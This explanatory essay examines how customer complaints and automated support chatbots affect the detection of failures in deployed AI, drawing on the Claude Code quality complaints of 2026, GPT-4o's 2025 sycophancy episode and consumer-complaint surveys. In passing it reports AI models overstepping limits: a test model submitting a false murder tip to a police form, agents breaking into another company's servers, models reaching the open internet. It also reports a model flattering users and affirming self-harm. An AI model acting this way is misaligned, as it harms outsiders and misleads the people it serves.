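# How automated customer support affects the detection of failures in deployed AI

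## What do complaints tell the people responsible for an AI system?

Over the past few years, many companies, including AI developers, have begun using chatbots or voice agents that run on large language models to give the first reply to customer support requests, and sometimes the only reply. Some customers contact support because an AI system has gone wrong, so their messages are evidence about the system as well as requests for help.

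Complaints are an oversight signal, meaning information that can alert those responsible for an AI system that it is failing or doing harm. Test results, server logs, press stories and outside research are oversight signals too, but with complaints, nobody has to guess the failure beforehand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for adverse event reporting, in which regulators collect reports of harm from products already in use and can learn of new dangers without having listed them in advance. The report also warns that many such events go unreported, apparently even where the law requires a report.

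Imagine a company that sells an AI assistant for preparing tax returns. After an update in February, the assistant omits a deduction for some users. Their returns look complete, and no error message appears. These users overpay their taxes, and anyone who wants to ask the company about it can reach only a support chatbot.

An incident is an event in which an AI system in use causes harm or comes close to causing it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish a flaw, which is a condition of the system, from the events that follow from it, so the fault in the February update is not itself an incident. On their definition, each return that goes to the tax office without the deduction is an incident, and so is a return whose owner notices the omission just before filing. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*,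 written for the OECD by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), uses a narrower definition that requires actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". Wei and Heim found no consensus on the definition as of July 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires reporting only of "serious incidents". The wider definition is more useful to a company looking for its own faults, since a near miss can reveal as much about the cause as a loss.

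A complaint is an expression of dissatisfaction to someone whom the sender expects to act on it. The international quality standard ISO 9000 has much the same definition, which the EU's railway agency reproduces in ERA's *Complaint*: dissatisfaction "where a response or resolution is explicitly or implicitly expected". NIST's *Complaint*, an entry in a US government glossary, adds that a complaint can be oral, so a phone call counts. Because the expectation can be implicit, a user can complain without saying so. If she writes "my refund is much smaller than last year, is that right?", she may have no idea that anything is broken, but she does expect someone to look into it. An ordinary support question can look identical on the screen, but a correct explanation settles it.

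Ratings carry less information than complaints. A thumbs-down click expresses dissatisfaction but doesn't ask for a reply, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removes the link to the user's ID before it uses the feedback, so whoever analyses the click can't write back to the user. Ratings are also rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks and found ratings on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns, and in 2% of conversations. The users who do leave ratings are self-selected, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions about Claude's ratings. In its sample for October 2024, about three-quarters of the ratings were thumbs up.

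The formal incident report is at the other extreme. The OECD framework has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Hardly any user of the tax assistant could describe the system's part in the event. Companies ask for less, though still more than most people would think to offer. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* lists details to include, such as steps to reproduce the problem, the time it occurred and, for programmers, the request ID. Somebody usually has to ask for the missing details to turn a complaint into a report.

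### From the failure to someone who can fix it

In the tax example a report has to get through seven steps, and it can drop out at any of them.

1. The failure happens: the assistant omits the deduction.
2. Someone notices, perhaps by holding this year's return next to last year's.
3. Someone speaks up. The economist Albert Hirschman called this voice, as against exit, which is leaving the product with or without giving a reason.
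4. The company receives the message. A post on a tax forum may never get that far.
5. A person or a program records the message as a possible fault in the assistant, and not as a question about refunds.
6. Someone links the record to others like it.
7. The linked records reach a person with the authority to investigate the update and withdraw it.

The reporting rate is the share of people affected by a failure whose reports the company receives and records, so it covers the stretch from the second step to the fifth. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 1,000 users lose the deduction, 200 notice, 20 write in, and the chatbot files five of those messages as possible faults. The reporting rate is then 0.5%. It can be far higher in other fields: Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. But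 a bird in an engine is hard to miss, and airline crews know where to report it. (The 0.6% for thumbs ratings is not a reporting rate at all, since most of those turns presumably contained no failure.)

Linking similar complaints can help reveal a fault in an AI system. One user with a low tax refund may have misread the form or earned more. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that a single bad experience need not imply a fault in the system, but an accumulation of similar ones may. Their model is VAERS, the US database of reactions after vaccination, whose staff look for reactions that are reported abnormally often for a given vaccine. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk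 fell mainly on younger men. This was possible only because the reports included the patients' age and sex. If each report had been shortened to "patient reports chest pain", analysts could still have counted the reports but would have had no way to tell which groups were most at risk.

Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must then respond. This process focuses on individual complaints. Academics who later analysed the complaints together found troubling trends. This is a mild case of filtering, in which a record exists but nobody reads it, or nobody compares it with the others. Filtering delays detection, and people continue to be harmed in the meantime, but a later reader can still recover the information.

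Complaints can also be destroyed, which is worse because no usable record of them is ever made. OpenAI's *AI phone support* describes a telephone line on which an AI agent answers general questions about ChatGPT and other products. The agent cannot submit a report, connect the caller to a person or start an escalation. OpenAI directs callers to web forms and a chat window for those purposes, and warns them not to assume that a call has created a report. A caller who describes a dangerous answer from ChatGPT and then hangs up has therefore not filed a report. The complaint may not be lost entirely, because OpenAI may keep recordings and transcripts to improve its services, and someone could in principle search them for faults. However, OpenAI separates the conversations from callers' numbers, so an investigator could not use these records to call back and ask what happened next.

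### How a support agent works

Fin is one widely used agent. Its maker, also called Fin, was named Intercom until May 2026, and Salesforce bought it in September. The company says the agent has more than 12,000 business customers and resolves two million conversations a week. Other products differ in detail, but the sequence below is broadly typical.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software rewrites a customer's message as a clearer query, searches the company's help articles and internal documents, and passes the highest-ranked passages to a language model, which writes an answer. A further check compares the answer with accuracy and safety standards before the customer receives it. The method bases answers on what the company has already written, which suits known problems, but a new fault will not have a help article yet.

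Meanwhile, the software classifies the conversation by attributes such as topic, sentiment and type of issue. If the company has connected its billing or order systems, the agent can also act on an account. For instance, it can check whether a return qualifies for a refund, pay the refund and confirm it to the customer without involving an employee.

By default, Fin, the automated agent, hands a conversation to a person when a customer clearly asks for one. If a customer is angry or stuck in a loop, Fin either hands over the conversation or offers to. It makes the offer only once per conversation, and skips it if the company's setup ends without assigning anyone. Companies can add their own rules, such as one that sends every conversation with the issue type "Bug" to a person. Fin's maker advises companies to write their escalation guidance for the narrowest possible situations, because broader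 guidance leads to more handoffs and a lower resolution rate.

Fin's term "escalation" covers all of this, which blurs the difference between a handoff and escalation in the stricter sense. The stricter sense means passing a report to someone with the authority to investigate its cause. An employee who takes over a chat, apologises and refunds the month's fee has completed a handoff, but the engineers may still not know about the problem.

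A case closes automatically when the customer stops replying. If the customer doesn't reply to Fin's last answer within 24 hours, Fin counts the conversation as solved and labels it an "assumed resolution". If the last message was a clarifying question from the agent, the conversation closes with no resolution state.

In the tax example, the user asks why her refund has shrunk. The agent finds an article on why refunds vary from year to year, summarises it and files the conversation under "refunds". She has not asked for a human and is not angry, so no handoff rule applies. She closes the window, and a day later the case counts as solved. If she had written "your update dropped my deduction", the classifier might well have labelled the conversation "Bug", but to write that, she would have needed to diagnose the fault herself.

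Software of this kind could also make the linking step easier than it was with human agents and paper files. Fin sells tools that group conversations by topic and show weekly shifts in volume, and a paid add-on includes incident detection. But much of the built-in learning is meant to improve customer support itself. Fin draws on conversations that the agent could not resolve to suggest changes to the help content. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar process in Presence, its platform for such agents, in which a coding model studies sessions and handoffs and proposes updates to the support agent. A better help article about shrinking refunds would not fix the tax assistant.

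Companies judge these agents largely by deflection, or containment, which is the share of support contacts that end without reaching a human agent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its English-language phone line resolved 75% of inbound issues without human help, and that it had cut handoffs by 15 percentage points in ten days. OpenAI said then that the line still handed some calls to people, but its later help page rules this out. Fin's average resolution rate, a related measure, is 76%. Neither figure shows how many of the callers had a fault to report.

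### Three situations that are easy to confuse

The tax assistant is an AI product with a chatbot for its support desk. The makers of the best-known AI models are partly in the same position. According to Anthropic's *How to get support*, free Claude users get help articles, the Fin chatbot, and staff help with deleting an account if they cannot do it themselves. Paying individual subscribers can reach the support team through the chatbot. Ordinary members of a company's Team plan cannot, and must ask the plan's owner to write on their behalf. On the larger Enterprise plan, the customer's administrators choose who may contact a person, and Anthropic's *Designate support contacts for human support* describes a setting under which nobody in the organisation can. Support is chatbot-only when users cannot reach a person, or cannot do so in practice. It can be chatbot-only for some users of a product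 and not others, and a company may still run separate forms for reporting harmful content.

Sometimes the support chatbot is itself the system that fails. Vecchioni (2026), in *I've been waiting over a month for Anthropic support to respond*, describes a billing problem over "Extra Usage", a charge on top of his Claude subscription. The support chatbot, Fin, sent him to a refund process that covers only subscriptions. He asked for a human on 7 March, was told that a member of the team would be with him, and had heard nothing more when he published his account on 8 April. Such failures are difficult to detect because the place to report the chatbot's wrong answer was the conversation with the chatbot, though one customer's account cannot show how common this is. Someone less sure of the billing rules might have believed the wrong answer and never written again.

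In the remaining situation, an automated system makes a decision about a person, on credit, benefits or an insurance claim, and the person can dispute it only through a bot. The people affected may never have chosen the system or seen it at work, and they may be unable to leave, since a claimant cannot take her benefits claim to a rival office. They also have less evidence of an error than a user of the tax assistant, who can at least compare two returns. Dai and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a bank whose lending algorithm refuses financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. Each applicant sees one refusal, which might be correct. Only a collection of reports that includes the applicants' race and finances could reveal the discrimination, and a bot does not build one by explaining each refusal separately.

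## Have complaints exposed AI failures that testing missed?

In at least two well-documented cases, users complained about an AI failure that the developer's own checks had not stopped. One involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in March and April 2026, and the other involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. Both developers published accounts of what their tests had shown before release, so we can examine how much the complaints added.

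### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Users had complained about Claude Code's quality for about six weeks before Anthropic explained the cause, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three separate changes.

Anthropic made the first of these changes on 4 March, when it lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers, and at high effort it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and a message inside the product explained the change. Users soon began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting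 easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed its decision.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made it continue deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had taken earlier actions, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

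On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's messages. The line instructed the model to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer, unless the task required more detail, and text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. But while investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They took the line out on 20 April.

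Only the 26 March bug is clearly a fault that tests missed and users noticed. Anthropic's tests had already shown that lower reasoning effort made results worse, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. A test eventually found the fault with the system prompt, although Anthropic might not have run that test so soon if nobody had complained.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, a condition testers could easily overlook. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

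When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, the newer Opus 4.7 model found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. As models improve, they may leave fewer bugs of this sort for users to find. But reviewing the code would not have shown Anthropic that its customers preferred slow, careful answers to quick ones.

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first could not easily tell them from the normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. As a made-up example, suppose users send 400 complaints about quality in an ordinary week. If people complain independently of one another, chance will typically move that total by about 20 in either direction (the square root of 400), so a fault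 that adds 30 complaints looks like a slightly bad week. But if the fault affects only sessions resumed after a long break, and those sessions usually produce nine of the 400 complaints, chance will typically move the smaller count by about three, and 30 extra complaints would stand out. The company can count this way only if its records show which sessions had been idle, because few users would think to mention it.

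The same bug probably caused a second set of complaints. Each deletion forced the servers to reprocess text they could otherwise have read from a cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. A support desk could easily file "my limit ran out early" under billing and "Claude keeps forgetting things" under product quality, and then nobody would compare them.

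Users could also be right that something was wrong but disagree with the company about the cause. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, whose LinkedIn profile describes her as a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed a long public complaint on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude*, she had analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and argued that the model's reasoning had become much shallower since February. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a text posted by benvanik with the same figures, ties the decline to an update that hid the model's thinking from users, and credits Claude with producing the analysis. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that this update changed only the display, not the thinking itself. Anthropic later listed three changes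 as causes, but none dates from February, so its account does not explain a decline that early. InfoQ nevertheless found that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report closely matched the three causes.

Anthropic ended its account by thanking the people who had used /feedback, a command inside Claude Code, or had posted specific, reproducible examples online. It wrote that these people "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". This is strong evidence because Anthropic was best placed to know how the problems were found, though it also had a reason to give angry customers credit. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

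Neither of the routes that Anthropic credited goes through its support chatbot. The episode is good evidence that complaints help when they reach engineers in a usable form, but it is no evidence that a message to the support desk would have reached them. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can keep logs, reproduce a fault and publish the result. Customers of the imaginary tax assistant could do little of this.

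### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when that meant encouraging their anger or an impulsive plan. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

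OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, the company's offline evaluations, which measure a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

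Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, noticed part of the problem before any customer complained. They worried mostly about the model's tone and style, and some felt that it was slightly "off", though the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

User ratings had also helped cause the failure. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones that score well. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the failure to too much weight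 on short-term feedback.

Ratings and written complaints can conflict because people give them at different times and about different things. A user rates one answer, usually just after reading it, and praise is pleasant to read. The harm may show only after many conversations, or only to someone else who sees the exchange. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected that the model called its users brilliant, visionary and even divine, and that this was manipulation. Users cannot express that objection with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and someone who sincerely wanted encouragement to starve might well have clicked thumbs up. Training on ratings also teaches a model to earn them, so a later rise in ratings is weaker evidence that the model has improved.

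How much the complaints contributed is less clear here than in the Claude Code case. OpenAI says it spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", and it thanked everyone who had spoken up, but it does not separate written complaints from the rest. The company reacted within three days, whereas the Claude Code bug lasted fifteen. One likely reason is that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and the flattery could appear in almost any conversation, while the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour.

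In both episodes, the people complaining turned out to be right. Companies rarely publish detailed accounts of waves of complaints that turned out to be unfounded, so these two cases can't show how often users report a decline that never happened.

### Users as auditors

Researchers had described the general pattern some years earlier. Algorithm audits are systematic checks of automated systems for bias or other harm, usually carried out by specialists. In *Everyday algorithm auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argued that such audits have major blind spots, because some serious problems come to light only when people use a system in daily life. They used the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for users noticing and investigating a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use.

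Testing misses some failures partly because experts can test only the hypotheses that occur to them. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and adds that users see an algorithm's effects in places where auditors never go. Lam and colleagues built a system that helps people without technical training form a hypothesis, find evidence for it and communicate the result. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues studied the strategies users adopt to find harmful behaviour, because researchers did not understand well why users are often so good at it.

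Noticing a harm is only part of the work, as the seven steps of the tax example suggest. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a tool for auditing generative AI that helps users notice possible harms and describe them in a way developers can act on. They drew on feedback from both users and developers. A support chatbot could in principle do something similar by asking customers what they expected to see and what they saw instead.

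But everyday auditors differ from ordinary customers. They are looking for faults and often have other people's examples to compare with their own. A customer in a private support chat wants her problem solved and can't see anyone else's conversation. The research shows that users can find faults that experts miss, but not how often customers find them by accident while asking for something like a refund.

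Public databases of AI incidents are a poor guide to how many failures first came to light through a complaint. The AI Incident Database lists details such as a system's alleged developer, the parties harmed, the date and the type of risk, none of which identifies who first noticed the failure. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers its cases automatically from news sources, according to a description on the AI Incident Database site, so any count based on it would largely measure what journalists hear about. It would miss complaints that companies settle in private and those that a regulator has not read, such as some of those about ChatGPT at the US Federal Trade Commission.

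### Failures that bring no complaints

Users cannot complain about failures they cannot perceive, such as the bias behind a single loan refusal. Even programmers can miss a fault if no one is watching the output. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in Claude Code's quality is obvious to a person working with it, but in an automated pipeline, where one program passes its results to the next, it may go unnoticed until three tasks later. As more AI systems work without a person reading each step, more failures will probably go unnoticed.

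Other failures harm people who are not customers. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one was a Philadelphia police page for gathering information on unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might know something about a case. The message was marked as spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

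It is hard to see how a complaint could have revealed this. The police were not using an Anthropic product, and the test had no customer who might have noticed that the model had gone too far. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model wrote in the first person as a witness and left the name and contact fields blank. An officer who read the tip would have seen a vague message from an anonymous member of the public. The officer might have spent some time on it but would have had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI system, let alone to work out whose.

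According to Novaknown, Anthropic found the tip itself on 28 September while reviewing its test records. The review had begun in July with cybersecurity tests and left the tests that seemed less risky until last. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* reports that Anthropic began checking its own models after OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The review did not start with a complaint from anyone affected.

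Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this case and similar ones as minimal, and the tip never reached a detective. The police, however, called the delay "unacceptable". Even if it did no harm, a false lead in a murder case was a near miss, so it counts as an incident.

### Complaints and other sources of detection

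The main ways of finding a failure overlap, but each has characteristic gaps.

| Source | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Faults that nobody foresaw, if users can see them and mind them; unusual conditions that testers did not reproduce | Hidden errors, harm to outsiders, and behaviour that users enjoy |
| Evaluations | Known kinds of fault before release, including small average changes such as a 3% drop | Anything without a test; conditions that differ from the test setup |
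| Usage monitoring | Patterns across many users, and actions that no person witnessed | Consequences outside the product; faults that look like satisfaction in the data |
| Outside research | Patterns across many people, such as discrimination; problems that a company has not looked for | Causes inside a company's systems; groups or products on which researchers have no data |

Laurenzo's report was both a complaint and outside research, and it had a weakness common to both. She could measure how Claude Code behaved on her own machines, but Anthropic held the code and server records that could establish the cause.

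Complaints also lead developers to improve their testing. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. The first few complaints about a new kind of failure are far more useful than later ones, because once they reveal the failure, the developer can often write a test for it and no longer has to depend on users to notice it in later versions.

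The strongest argument against relying on complaints at all is that a developer could use software to check every conversation for faults. Anthropic already does this for tests on a very large scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four cases in which models had reached the open internet. Scanning works well when the evidence is in the transcript and somebody has decided what to look for. The Philadelphia tip was in the transcript from the night the model sent it, but 72 days passed before anyone looked.

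Some evidence of AI failures never enters the transcript. A tax assistant may leave out a deduction that shows up only on a receipt the user did not upload or on last year's return. A monitor that reads her session would find a polite exchange and a finished form. The user can compare this year's return with last year's, but the company will learn about the missing deduction only if she reports it.

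## Who complains, who leaves and who says nothing?

A user who notices that her tax software missed a deduction can report the error, buy a different program next year, or pay the extra tax and say nothing. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked how such choices affect an organisation whose quality is declining, and much of the later research on complaining starts from his answer.

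### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman assumed that any organisation will sometimes get worse for reasons it could fix if its managers found out in time. Managers can find out because customers leave, which reduces revenue (exit), or because customers tell them (voice). Hirschman (2008) noted in *Exit and voice* that the two are not mutually exclusive, so someone can complain first and cancel later.

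Exit helps only if customers don't all leave at once, because the firm needs time to fix the problem. Hirschman thought a mixture of alert and inert customers was best. The alert ones warn the firm by leaving, and without that warning it may see no reason to change. The inert ones keep paying while the firm recovers.

But when customers can leave easily, they may also complain less. Complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing, while switching to a good competitor is quick. The customers who care most about quality are likely to switch first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* describes Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railways. Businesses that shipped cargo could have been the railways' loudest critics, but they soon switched to trucks. The railways lost the customers most likely to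 press for better service, and the managers did not much mind the lost revenue because the government owned and subsidised the railways. Hirschman thought the same could happen to public schools if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones.

A customer who is loyal to an organisation stays for a while after its quality drops, which gives her a reason to try to improve it. Managers are more likely to listen if they believe she will eventually leave.

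Some evidence suggests that competition affects complaining as Hirschman expected. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo show that the relationship could go either way in theory, but their data on local telephone service gave his conjecture considerable support. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a model in which customers are more likely to complain in markets dominated by a few firms. They tested it on tweets to major US airlines and found that people tweeted more when an airline's quality fell, especially where that airline ran a large share of the flights.

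An individual can usually switch from one AI assistant to another in minutes. Hirschman's reasoning therefore suggests that the developer should expect to get few complaints and to lose its most demanding users early. A company that has built its own software around one model would find it harder to leave and might complain more.

### What a departure tells the company

When customers leave, a company can tell that something is wrong, but rarely what. It has the date of each cancellation and sometimes the customer's stated reason. The customer may have found the product too expensive, finished the job she bought it for, or lost patience with its mistakes. For the tax assistant, the signal also comes late, because people file once a year and a user who leaves over the February update may not return the following February. If she was using a free version, the company loses no subscription revenue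 when she leaves.

Customers can leave a firm without its revenue falling. Hirschman pointed out that if all the firms in a market have the same fault, dissatisfied customers may just move between them, so each firm gains about as many as it loses. This could happen with AI assistants, since several of them share weaknesses such as sycophancy.

Dissatisfied customers can do more than leave or complain. *Extending the Hirschman Model* proposes adding avoidance, grudge-holding and retaliation. Many people do nothing. Chatbot users can also easily ask again in different words. A frustrated user who does this stays, sends more messages and may eventually get what she wanted, so her extra messages can be mistaken for enthusiasm in usage data.

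### How many problems become complaints?

The classic attempt to count unspoken complaints is a 1975 survey reported in *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977). Interviewers conducted 2,419 telephone interviews with households in 34 US cities, asking about purchases in 26 product categories and eight service categories, from cars and cosmetics to dental care.

For each purchase, the interviewer first asked how satisfactory it had been. If the answer was unfavourable, the interviewer then asked, "What was the problem?" If it was favourable, the interviewer asked how the purchase could have been better. Best and Andreasen called problems reported in answer to the first follow-up question "strong" and those reported in answer to the second "weak". This method finds problems that people would not have thought to mention, including many small ones. About a fifth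 of purchases had a problem that went beyond price.

Households took no action on 60% of the problems they perceived. They complained about roughly a third, nearly always to the seller, and in 6% of cases their only response was to change brands, sellers or habits. Complaints reached third parties, such as a Better Business Bureau or a court, in 1.2% of cases. Responses varied a lot by product. Among people who did anything about bad cosmetics, about half stopped buying them, while about nine in ten of those who acted on a bad home repair complained, since they could not fix the problem by switching to another product.

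Ross and Littlefield (1978), in *Complaint as a Problem-Solving Mechanism*, criticized the survey for using interviewers from Call For Action, an activist consumer group, who had trained only at a brief convention. They also thought that the extensive probing had magnified very minor defects. Counting many trivial problems would lower the share of problems that people complained about.

Ross and Littlefield's own study found a much higher rate of complaints. They surveyed 398 people who had bought a washing machine or colour television from one Denver retailer, and about 80% of the dissatisfied customers had complained to the retailer. However, that figure is based on only about 80 reports of dissatisfaction, the customers were mostly middle class, and the survey reached only 40% of its sample. The gap between the two studies also narrows when similar problems are compared. In Best and Andreasen's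 data, people complained about 73% of strong problems with televisions, but only 54% of those with washers and dryers.

Newer surveys disagree just as much. Customer Care Measurement & Consulting runs the National Customer Rage Survey, which goes back to a 1976 study for the White House. Its *2020 National Customer Rage Study* (2020) surveyed 1,026 people online and found that 72% of households with a problem had complained about the most serious one. AZ Big Media's *Customer rage hits record levels, ASU research shows* (2025) reports that 77% of the 1,000 people in the 2025 wave had had a problem with a product or service in the past year, up from 66% in 2020.

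Qualtrics, which sells software for managing customer experience, reports a much lower figure in *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025). In its survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, 29% communicated directly with the organisation after a bad experience, 7.5 percentage points fewer than in 2021, and 30% told nobody, up nine points. Qualtrics concludes that companies should pay more attention to indirect signals, such as reviews and behavioural data. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. The trend alone can't show whether automated support contributed to the decline in direct feedback.

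Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each survey counts as a problem.

| Survey | What it counts | Share that led to a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Best and Andreasen, 1975 interviews | Every problem, however small, including high prices | About 33% |
| The same interviews | Problems that went beyond price | 42% |
| The same interviews | Strong problems that went beyond price | 52% |
| Ross and Littlefield | Dissatisfaction with a washing machine or television from one shop | About 80% |
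| Customer Care Measurement & Consulting, 2020 | The household's most serious problem of the year | 72% |
| Qualtrics, 2025 | Bad experiences with organisations | 29% |

Suppose a household has problems with ten purchases in a year and complains only about the worst. A survey about its most serious problem will correctly record a complaint rate of 100%, and a survey about every purchase will correctly record that it complained about 10% of its problems. The second kind of figure is usually more relevant for detecting faults in an AI system, because a serious fault can look minor to each person it affects. A refund that is $60 too small is unlikely to be anyone's most serious problem of the year, even if the same error affects 100,000 people.

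### Whose problems, and which ones?

Best and Andreasen found that both the people who complained and the problems they complained about were unrepresentative. This makes a low complaint rate matter more, because a company cannot get a fair picture of its problems by multiplying the number of complaints it receives.

The researchers sorted households into four groups by income, education and occupation. The poorest group perceived problems with 15.8% of its purchases and the richest group with 21.6%. The poorest group also complained about a smaller share of the problems it perceived, 38% against 46%. For every 1,000 purchases, the richest group therefore made about 99 complaints and the poorest about 61. Black households complained less than white households at most levels of socioeconomic status, although some of the groups compared were small.

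Poorer people probably weren't buying better goods. Best and Andreasen suggest instead that they expected shoddy products or felt powerless to protest about them. Ross and Littlefield found an even larger gap between income groups in Denver, where 18% of the lowest income group and 51% of the highest said they had had problems with appliances. But Ross and Littlefield noted that none of these studies could measure how many products were defective, so Best and Andreasen's explanation remains a guess.

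Findings differ more on what happens after people complain. In 1975 the share of complaints that ended satisfactorily did not differ significantly between the four groups. But *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2025) reports that complainants who described themselves as upper class were nearly twice as satisfied with the outcome as everyone else. Companies may treat richer customers better now, or richer customers may have become better at complaining. The surveys also measured class differently, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

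For the tax assistant, such a bias could affect which fault the company repairs first. Suppose one bug removes a tax credit for low earners, another removes a deduction for people with investment income, and each affects the same number of users. If those users behaved like the households of 1975, the second bug would bring in about 60% more complaints. A company that ranked faults by complaints would put it first, although losing the credit might hurt low earners far more.

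The kind of fault matters at least as much. Best and Andreasen distinguished "manifest" problems, such as a broken product, a wrong item or a billing error, from "judgmental" ones, such as poor design, durability or workmanship. A buyer with a manifest problem only has to show the seller the facts. With a judgmental problem, the buyer and seller may agree on the facts but disagree about whether anything is wrong.

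Clear-cut faults came to mind more easily. When people mentioned that a product had broken completely, 73% of the time they did so without the extra prompt. For design faults the figure was 38%. People were then much more likely to complain about the clear-cut faults:

| | Clear-cut faults | Faults that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong problems | 66% | 42% |
| Weak problems | 52% | 24% |

As a result, design faults made up 11.6% of the problems people perceived but only 6.4% of the complaints, while partial breakage made up 11.7% of the problems and 16.9% of the complaints. The true difference is probably larger, because if a household had two problems with one purchase and complained about either, the survey counted both as voiced. A household that noticed a design fault but complained only about a wrong bill would be counted as having complained about both.

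Ross and Littlefield's criticism casts less doubt on the gap between clear-cut and judgement faults than on the overall complaint rate. Probing may well have produced too many trivial problems, but the gap also appears among the strong problems, which people mentioned without the extra prompt.

### What makes people complain

People in the 1975 survey complained more often about more severe problems. They complained about 58% of problems when both the purchase and the type of problem were usually expensive, and 32% when both were usually cheap.

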